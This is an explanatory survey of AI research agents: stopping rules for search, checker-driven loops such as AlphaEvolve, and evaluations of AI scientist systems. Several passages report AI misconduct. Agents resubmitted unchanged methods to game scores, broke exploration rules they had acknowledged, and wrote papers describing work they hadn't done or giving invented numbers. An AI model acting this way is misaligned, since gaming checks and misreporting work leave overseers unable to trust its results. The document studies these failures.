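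Raising the search limit alone does much less. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit on each tool from 10 calls to 100. Its average number of searches rose only from about 8 to 14, and its BrowseComp score only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The model often stopped because it had concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When the scaffold displayed the remaining budget after every step, the model scored 12.8% with a limit of 10 calls and 14.6% with a limit of 100.

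Other systems reach their step limit before they finish. This caused many of the failures in *Search More, Think Less* (2026), and raising the limit improved the success rate. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of Korean questions, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by one point and raised another's by four. Most models there used more searches when they failed than when they succeeded, probably because hard questions cause both long runs and wrong answers. The length of a run alone is therefore a poor measure of whether the extra searching helped.

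An outside program can also keep an AI scientist system working when it would otherwise stop too early. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, put such a program around an agent trying to improve a wildfire model. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, tended to write its report after finding one defensible mechanism. The program checked the work against the original requirements and could reopen a run that the agent had declared finished. In one case it made the agent try more combinations, but none justified replacing the starting model.

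### The question and the method

In February 2025 FutureSearch, which evaluates research tools on web questions with known answers, published two cases in *Deep Research - When to Persist and When to Adapt?*. The first question asked for the original source of a claim that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers, "according to data from CyberSeek". OpenAI's deep research tried to read CyberSeek's interactive map and failed. It mentioned job-posting data from the company Lightcast, but gave up and cited the claim itself as the source. Perplexity's system kept looking and correctly answered Lightcast.

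The second question was how many excess deaths per million people there had been in the United Kingdom by the end of 2023, according to the website Our World in Data. Perplexity's system sent nearly the same query six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. The figure was in an interactive graph and a downloadable data set, but the system never managed to read either. OpenAI's system also failed. It considered looking at posts by the people behind the data but didn't.

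Perplexity's system kept working on the question in both cases, but in the second it also kept using a method that wasn't working. OpenAI's system dropped the first question when its method failed. To succeed, a system has to stay on the question and change methods when one fails. Two cases are too few to show how often either system failed in these ways, and both systems have changed since.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability under controlled conditions in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave models questions that needed two linked facts, then broke the search tool so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. In one version the models also had a slower backup tool that worked. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had tried the backup on only 17% of questions, and its success rate was 5%, down from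 50% when the main tool worked.

A scaffold can prompt this kind of change. When Liu and colleagues' system proposes an answer, it checks whether the evidence satisfies each condition in the question, contradicts it or leaves it unverified. If several conditions remain unverified but the lead seems promising, the system continues. If it finds a contradiction or lacks the budget to pursue the lead, it starts another approach to the same question with a short summary of what failed.

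### A rule for stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies coding agents, distinguishes stopping before the evidence is sufficient from carrying on uselessly afterwards. A simple rule can balance the two risks. Let p be the chance that the next step corrects the answer, V the value of a correct answer and c the cost of the step. The system should continue while

p × V > c.

If a correct answer earns 10 points and each step deducts 0.3, another step is worth taking when its chance of correcting a wrong answer exceeds its chance of replacing a correct answer with a wrong one by more than 3 percentage points. The risk of losing a correct answer may help explain why forcing models to search for too long lowered their scores.

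The rule can fail when it looks only one step ahead. Suppose a system needs a company's accounts from a register that accepts only company numbers. One step finds the number and another opens the accounts. Each costs 0.3. The number alone can't correct the answer, but the two steps together have a 40% chance of doing so and gaining 10. The expected net gains are

one step: 0 × 10 − 0.3 = −0.3

two steps: 0.4 × 10 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.4.

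A system that considers one step at a time stops immediately and gives up an expected gain of 3.4. It would also stop at the start of any chain of linked pages, because only the last page has the answer. Adaptive search is most useful for questions that require following such a chain.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that a system that decides whether to continue by looking only one step ahead can err only by stopping too soon. If one more step is worth taking, the best possible policy also continues, since it could take that step and then stop. They also proved a limit on how many steps the best policy takes on average. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, the system has a 60% chance of being right, and each step subtracts 0.3 from the final value. Answering now is worth 6 on average, and knowing the truth would raise that to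 10, so the best policy takes at most (10 − 6) / 0.3, or about 13, steps on average, although a particular run might take longer.

We can fix the rule by valuing each step as if the system will continue in the best way afterwards, which is the definition *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses. The first search for the company number then gets credit for the accounts it makes available. But to calculate this value exactly, we would have to consider everything that later searches might return, which is as impractical as writing out a complete research plan.

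Developers instead let a search continue through some poor steps before stopping it. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) stops a search only after several steps in a row have added little of value. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), a controller outside the model counts the new documents each search finds. If the count stays near zero, the controller intervenes, and it stops the run only after several interventions have failed. Requiring two poor steps in a row would keep the search for the accounts from ending too early, but a longer chain would require allowing more.

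When a question asks for a complete list, every item found so far may be correct while others are still missing. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) argues that the system then has to judge whether its list is likely to be complete.

### Judging the evidence and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues found that models can keep searching even when they judge the results useless. Each model whose judgments they recorded rated at least 97% of the results from a broken tool as useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered on no more than 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

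Telling the smaller models about their limit of eight actions mostly made them wait until the last one. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches on a broken tool without improving their success. A written instruction to answer after five useless results only partly worked, so the researchers had the scaffold enforce it by blocking every action except answering. Averaged over six conditions, including some in which the tool recovered, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

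Only Claude Sonnet 5's stopping partly followed the evidence without help, so stronger models may need less help from the scaffold. The threshold of five also suited this experiment because any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures, but a real source might recover later.

A system could use its confidence in an answer to estimate p, because a step can correct an answer only if the answer is wrong. An overconfident model will underestimate p and stop too soon. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in small research models. One model, trained only to give correct answers, was right 37% of the time on average, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points.

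If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's stated confidence averaged about 89%. Suppose the next search would correct one wrong answer in ten. Since 63% of the answers were wrong, the true chance of a correction is 0.63 × 0.1, or 6.3%, well above the 3% at which searching stops being worthwhile. But at 89% confidence, the model would calculate the chance as 0.11 × 0.1, or 1.1%, and stop searching.

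Xu and colleagues reduced the average error to about 18 points without lowering accuracy. They asked the model for its confidence after each search and again after the answer, and treated the last two estimates as bets. A correct answer earned a reward in proportion to the stated confidence, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. They limited each bet to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weakness is that a model with a 60% chance of being right earns most by betting the maximum, just as one with a 95% chance does. The reward therefore encourages the model to separate probable successes from probable failures, but not to state the exact odds.

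Before this training, the confidence models reported was better calibrated after their last search than after they answered. This is useful for a stopping rule, which needs the estimate before the system commits to an answer.

Long reports are harder because they have no single correct answer. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system that splits a report into smaller questions and updates its confidence in each conclusion whenever it thinks, searches or reads. On XBench-DS questions, the model's normalized calibration error was 0.34, only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36.

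Even perfect confidence in this sense would not be enough for a system to stop at the right time. It can correctly estimate that its answer is probably wrong and have no promising place left to search, in which case it should stop and say so. It also has to act on its estimates. Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to estimate its chances of success if it answered immediately and if it continued. Its estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

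### Whether the rule needs a standing goal

The stopping rule doesn't require the system to have a goal that lasts beyond the question. The user can decide how much a correct answer is worth, the developer can set the penalty for each step, and the chance of a correction depends on the evidence. The system doesn't need these numbers after it answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a counter in the scaffold was enough, and it reset to zero for the next question.

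The right penalty for a step depends on what else the system could be doing, but the model doesn't need goals about other tasks to account for this. A scheduler can raise the penalty when other questions are waiting, without giving the model the reason.

Training complicates this, because most models have no explicit values for V and c and instead learn when to stop from the rewards they receive. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning shortened a search agent's runs partly by making it less likely to check every condition before answering. A tendency like that persists across every question the model receives. It would amount to a standing goal if the model pursued shorter runs as an end, for instance by skipping a safety check on an unrelated task to save a step. Training might produce such a goal, but a system doesn't need one to stop at a sensible point, because a budget and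 a counter in the scaffold can stop it.

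## Hard problems where answers can be checked automatically

An automatic checker is a program that scores or verifies a candidate answer without human judgement. A scaffold can use the results to decide when to stop a search, which answers to keep or discard, and where the model starts next. This lets a system work on a problem for days while each call to the model does a short, local job.

### AlphaEvolve, step by step

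AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, the user describes the problem and supplies a simple program that already solves it, usually badly. The user normally also provides the evaluator, which runs and scores candidate programs.

Suppose the problem is to pack items into bins that hold 150 units. The items have sizes from 20 to 100 and arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The starting program uses a rule called Best Fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The evaluator packs 100 sequences of items and measures how many bins the rule uses beyond a theoretical minimum. The loop, which *ThetaEvolve* (2025) sets out in detail, then runs as follows:

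1. The outer program picks a good earlier program, the parent, from a database.
2. It puts the parent and its score into a prompt and calls a language model.
3. The model writes a changed version, the child.
4. The evaluator runs the child within a time limit and scores it.
5. The outer program stores the child with its score, ranks the database again, deletes weak programs if it is full, and returns to step 1.

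If an item of size 60 arrives when two bins have 65 and 100 units left, Best Fit puts it in the first and leaves a gap of 5 that no item can fill. The model might generate a rule that avoids gaps smaller than 20. It can do this without memory of earlier attempts or a plan for later ones. Later calls can start from the rule if it works, and a failed rule wastes one call.

The system as a whole chooses adaptively and persists, mostly because of the outer program and the evaluator. The search is also wasteful. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four such systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The best program was usually only four to six generations from the starting one, although each run had 100 iterations.

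Some of the later progress didn't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the numbers in them with a standard statistical method, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

### Autoresearch and ordinary optimisers

In autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent runs more of the loop. A person writes instructions in a text file. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and reads a score for how well the model predicts text. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version, then tries another edit. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger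 model by 11%.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared this agent with older methods. One was TPE, a statistical program that estimates which settings tend to give good results. TPE could change only 14 settings, within ranges people had chosen, while the agent could rewrite the code. Each method had 24 hours of training time and ran three times. Lower scores are better, and the starting code scored about 0.991.

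| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, no language model | 0.9768 |
| Statistical optimiser with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE and the Opus agent effectively tied, since the gap between them is much smaller than the variation between runs. Newer models might do better, but the best result came from a hybrid in which a statistical program kept track of the search and the language model made suggestions on 30% of the trials. Two methods that relied on Qwen3.5-27B to learn from the full history chose settings that ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random choice did (56%), compared with 11% for TPE. At least for a model of that size, a statistical program made better use of the search history than the language model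 did.

### Memory and experiments

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested what a persistent agent adds to a loop like AlphaEvolve's, using the bin-packing problem above with the evaluator's sequences hidden. In OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the model wrote each candidate in a single fresh request. In the paper's own system, agents kept one conversation throughout the search and could write and run experiments before submitting a candidate. A third version kept the conversation but removed the experiments. The table shows the percentage of bins used beyond the theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs with each of three models.

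| Design | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh request for each candidate | 5.74 | 5.54 | 6.13 |
| Persistent agents, no experiments | 5.54 | 6.30 | 5.98 |
| Persistent agents with experiments | 3.42 | 4.46 | 3.70 |

A long memory alone made no clear difference, either here or on a factory-scheduling problem, but the experiments made a large difference. In one run, an agent generated its own sequences and found that gaps too small for any item caused 58% of Best Fit's waste. It built a new rule from that finding, and its first submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

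The experiments made runs more expensive, however. With GLM, a run with experiments cost $4.48, compared with $0.69 for an OpenEvolve run, and the two designs did about equally well for the same spending. With the other two models, the agents with experiments did better than OpenEvolve even at equal cost.

Persistence may matter more when an agent can learn about the problem by submitting guesses to the checker. On 12 problems that required finding an equation to fit data, the persistent agents without experiments met the accuracy target on eight, while LLM-SR, which writes each candidate in a single request, met it on three. One equation contained a hidden frequency. An agent without experiments found the frequency by repeated guessing, on its 107th submission, while two of the three agents with experiments had it in their first. Each system ran only once per problem, and LLM-SR differs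 from the agents in other ways besides memory.

### Fifty physics calculations

Even when the answer to a hard question is easy to check, the system answering it may not have access to the checker. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Only the graders had the answers, so an agent couldn't submit guesses and keep the best one.

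GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding scaffold Codex, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. It could search the web and write and run scripts for numerical and symbolic work, but it had no hints. In one problem, the agent had to calculate a quantity for a four-dimensional black-hole model that a 2020 paper had worked out in five dimensions. It needed to find or recall the paper, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 got the problem wrong because they used formulas that hold only in five dimensions.

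Without web search, Astra still got 46 right. Two of its extra failures were problems it wrongly dismissed as impossible. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so chance may explain some of the difference. Chandra and colleagues think the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. They didn't test any agent without scripts, so it is unclear how many problems Astra could have solved by reasoning alone.

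Processing more text didn't make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also running in Codex, processed about 27 times as much text as Astra and solved 27 problems. In similar work in March, described in *Vibe physics*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) still supplied much of the direction, guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a single research calculation over two weeks and more than 110 drafts. That project did, however, produce a full paper.

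### Proofs found by AI

A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so a system can test its own work. But when Lean rejects a proof, it doesn't score how promising the approach was. A loop that keeps the best candidate therefore needs another way to compare failed proofs, such as counting the intermediate results they establish.

In early November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. The system clearly persisted, but it could have been either one agent with a long memory or a program that kept starting new attempts from earlier partial results. The length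 of the run also doesn't show how far ahead the system planned.

Agents don't always need an expert's guidance to solve the hard problems people pose. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, in some cases after prompts from people with no formal mathematical expertise.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a team of agents that also chose its own problems in several theoretical fields. People supplied the field, the computing and rules for how the team should work, so they did some of the organising in advance. Fresh agents reviewed the results and Lean checked some claims, but human review was incomplete.

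### Agents that reduce alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Results could be checked automatically because they chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each failure in small open models.

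For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the share would be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of its shares on three to five tests. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17, so a method that does well on two tests but poorly on the third gets a low overall score. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

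Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each attempt was a new session, which the agent began by reading a file of its earlier attempts, a leaderboard and a forum where all five posted results. It then chose a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 that had been scored. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

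So a system can pursue a research aim for two days even when no session lasts longer than one attempt. The shared records seem to help. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the improvement from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each version ran only once.

### ScientistTwo and published results

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems from machine-learning papers accepted at leading conferences. People supplied the problems, the data sets and the measures of success. ScientistTwo looks for weaknesses in the published method, proposes ideas, tests them on part of the benchmark and then on all of it, and writes a paper. At most stages, one agent produces a candidate and another accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for changes. An ordinary program loop keeps the system trying, up to a limited number of rounds.

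ScientistTwo improved on the published result in 86 of the 107 problems. Among those 86, the average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. These figures measure benchmark performance, not the importance of the ideas. The system picks its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, so part of each gain may be luck.

The researchers used AI reviewers to judge the papers themselves. One reviewer, which was not used to develop the system, accepted 72.1% of the 86 papers. On the problems from one conference's highlighted papers, it accepted 69.4% of ScientistTwo's papers and 96.9% of the human originals.

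### Where the persistence lies

These cases could show that hard problems don't need a persistent agent, since each of AlphaEvolve's model calls lasts for one candidate and each of Chen and colleagues' sessions lasts for one attempt. We could also say that persistence is still present, in the outer program and stored results of those two systems and in Astra's single session of reasoning and running scripts. Both readings fit the facts, and their predictions differ only for a system with no persistence anywhere.

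To test this, researchers could keep the model, the checker and the spending the same and run four versions:

| | Results not passed on | Results passed on by the outer program |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session for each candidate | Independent attempts | A loop like AlphaEvolve's |
| One long session | Persistence in the agent | Persistence in both |

If independent attempts did as well as the other three versions, these problems wouldn't need persistence. If they did worse, but either kind of memory alone did as well as both together, the system would need persistence, but either kind would be enough. All four versions should be able to run experiments, because Peng and colleagues found that experiments mattered more than memory. Their study compared, without experiments, the two versions in the right-hand column and found no clear difference, but it didn't test fresh sessions with experiments.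 Chen and colleagues' agents used much the same setup as that untested version, but their study had no long-session version for comparison.

Agents making independent attempts would probably do worse than agents sharing their work. In tests on formal proofs and code for graphics chips, small teams that shared their work usually beat the same number of agents working alone.

For the physics problems, the equivalent test would limit the reasoning and scripts in each session and have an outer program start the next one from short notes. Long reasoning can partly replace outside work. In Peng and colleagues' study, DeepSeek couldn't run code under OpenEvolve and wrote 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, mostly reasoning. When it could experiment, it wrote about 1,000 tokens per request. The long reasoning cost more and led to worse programs on average.

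None of these designs requires a standing goal. With a new evaluator, the same loop works just as hard on a different problem.

### Why cheap checking works, and where it runs out

Fast checking lets a system succeed even if most of the model's suggestions fail. In Karpathy's run, 20 of 700 experiments helped, or about 2.9%. At that rate, 100 independent experiments have about a 95% chance of producing at least one improvement. Running them takes a little over eight hours at five minutes each, but would take nearly two years if each needed a week in a laboratory.

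A fixed score also protects against goal drift. An agent can drop a condition from its notes over a long run, but the evaluator still applies the same test to every candidate. This only helps if the user included the condition in the evaluator.

The loop becomes much less reliable when the test is noisy. Suppose a test passes every real improvement but also 5% of useless changes. Out of 1,000 candidates, with improvements as common as in Karpathy's run, about 29 real improvements and 49 useless changes would pass. In biomedicine, as Zitnik points out, tests are slow and expensive as well as noisy, so a system can't just generate thousands of candidates and keep the ones that pass.

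Agents can also raise a score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Overfitting can have the same effect without any attempt to cheat. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming contest entries on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of the problems.

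Someone also has to decide what to score, and even a perfect checker doesn't determine which problems are worth checking. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and adjusting what the system should optimise. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the strongest improvements came where the checks were strongest. Formal verification was the strongest check, and a model's judgement of its own work was the weakest.

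The same limit applies to automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in this research are hard to supervise, and that people and agents may miss the same systematic errors in them. Success on ten measurable failures is therefore weak evidence that agents can do those tasks well.

In physics, a researcher has to choose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is an answer to check. When the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are not good at this.

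## Experiments without an automatic check

Most research questions have no automatic checker to pick out the few ideas that work. The researcher has to choose what to measure, decide whether a bad result counts against the idea or only against the experiment, and judge when the evidence is strong enough to report. AI scientist systems have attempted all three tasks, mostly in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer.

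### The AI Scientist

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. A person names a subfield or theme, and the system works through four phases in order.

The system first builds a list of ideas, each with a title, an argument for why it is interesting and a plan for experiments. It searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that is too close to existing work.

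The system then runs the experiments. In the simpler version, people supply working code and the system carries out its plan step by step. In the open-ended version, the system writes the code itself and explores many variants as a tree, where each branch modifies an earlier program. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then runs ablations. Each stage starts from the best program of the previous one.

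The tree lets the system leave a failing program and branch from an earlier one, but only within one idea. Because the phases run in order, the system responds to a disappointing result by changing the code while keeping the same question.

After each experiment, the system writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. In the third phase, it uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference template section by section, and searches the literature in 20 rounds for papers to cite.

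In the last phase, an Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted in 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 66%. Human reviewers also reached 66% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, which makes it a poor guide to whether a paper is finished.

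The team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep-learning ideas that hadn't worked as hoped. The organisers agreed to this in advance, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned beforehand. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

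This was the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed standard peer review, but the workshop's standard was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so one success in three submissions overstates how often the system produces an acceptable paper.

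Yamada and colleagues list several common failures: naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the main idea correctly, a lack of rigour, mistakes in running experiments, repeated figures and inaccurate citations. Papers improved with newer models and more experiments, although the evidence for this comes from the Automated Reviewer's scores.

### Two unpublished questions

Peer review is an unreliable test even with human reviewers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both problems and proposes a different test, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the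 central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asked how to control the personality a chatbot adopts. The TabPFN paper, led from the University of Toronto, sought a detector that warns when new data fall outside what a model of tabular data can handle.

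For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of model credit, separate credit for GPUs, its own computer and web access. It could hand work to subagents and request reviews from AI tools. The scaffold was OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. The agents initially had five days. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewers had rejected, along with a list of what they would do with more time, and the researchers gave them a sixth day.

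| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of model credit used | just over a third | about 41% |

The overall scores mean "reject" and "strong reject". Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

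The engineering went much better than they had expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and retrieved reviews by email, although nine of the eleven who answered that question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The only technical problem the agents couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed. The graders also praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

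The problems came after those first hypotheses. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and stopped after five hours without testing the other two. It had also aimed to show that training a personality trait would change behaviour the training hadn't covered, but gave this up after one early test. It then used a lot of compute to confirm the negative result on larger models.

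The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. It then went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a weak rejection.

Both agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that the human graders later considered most damaging, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents addressed the minor points and did not change the basic design. David Africa, who co-wrote the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

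The agents also failed to follow instructions. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore, then broke them. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

However, Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in either paper. Subagents reported false or invented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

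### How far two cases can be trusted

A bad scaffold is the most obvious explanation for these failures. An expert quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news article, thought a scaffold with tighter constraints could solve some of the problems. The OpenClaw bug also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, losing some context each time.

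To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold got a review of its paper and set the agent to work again. This agent clearly improved on the earlier one by using real data that had changed over time or between settings. However, its experiments were still too small, and it made no original contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses. By the time it began testing one on a larger scale, it had little money left.

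The repeat makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the results, but the evidence comes from only two questions and very few runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way and had coauthored the evaluation, so they may have undervalued approaches that differed from theirs. Several of the evaluation's leaders were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The reviews were released, so others can check the verdicts, and the harshest criticisms concern specific faults that other experts can look for.

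The instructions may also have encouraged one of the failures, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure. An agent with no positive result had little choice but to write up a negative one, although it could have looked for a better approach first.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Other tests suggest that the difficulty remains. In October 2026, Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) asked recent leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects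 of employees.

The largest of these tests, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), covered more fields of science, including plasma physics and computational chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied a direction for following up their own work and the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents then wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Other agents therefore can't be assumed to be as honest as those in the shadow evaluations, whose honesty may have depended on the instruction to check every subagent's work.

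### What a failed experiment can mean

Suppose an agent looking for the TabPFN detector tries a signal from inside the model, and the signal seems no better than chance. The signal may carry no useful information, in which case the hypothesis is wrong. The test may use too little data to reveal a modest effect. The measure may be poor, for example if it scores only sudden changes and the signal responds to gradual ones. Or the code may have a bug and compare a data set with itself.

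When an experiment fails, the agent should try another idea if the hypothesis is wrong, collect more data if the test is too weak, replace the measure if it is poor, and fix the code if it has a bug. If the agent guesses the cause wrongly, it may abandon a good idea or spend days tuning a bad one.

Some invented numbers show how much the strength of a test matters. Suppose each of six approaches independently has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

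1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

A weak test passes a working approach 30% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. If an approach fails this test, the chance that it works is still

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16.

After all six fail, the chance that at least one works is still 1 − 0.844⁶, or about 64%. If the test were strong enough to pass a working approach 90% of the time, six failures would reduce that chance to about 14%. Six failures in quick tests are therefore weak evidence that nothing works, even ignoring the approaches the agent never thought of. Viet Nguyen, the TabPFN paper author who graded the agent's work, made much the same objection to its conclusion.

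*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a system for diagnosing failed experiments. In many earlier systems, a model reads the logs and writes one explanation, which tends to focus on whatever is most noticeable or easiest to edit. SAGE has the model propose several explanations before it changes anything, a method called multi-hypothesis failure attribution.

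If an experiment has produced no measurement at all, SAGE treats this as a bug and tries to repair the code. Otherwise it summarises how the results changed over successive attempts. One of its figures compares the last improvement with the first:

D = 1 − (last gain / first gain).

If the first revision gained 10 points and the latest gained half a point, D is 0.95, a sign that progress has stalled. The model then proposes three to five explanations, each a problem with either the method or the design of the experiment, and cites evidence from the run for each. A separate model call, instructed to be sceptical, scores how serious each problem is.

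SAGE uses a fixed rule to choose an action based on the top explanation. A design problem leads to a new test, and a method problem usually leads to a revised method. SAGE discards the hypothesis only if the flaw seems fatal, and at most twice. If another model call judges with enough confidence that the experiment produced valid data, SAGE has to refine its approach instead, so that it doesn't discard an idea merely because the effect was small.

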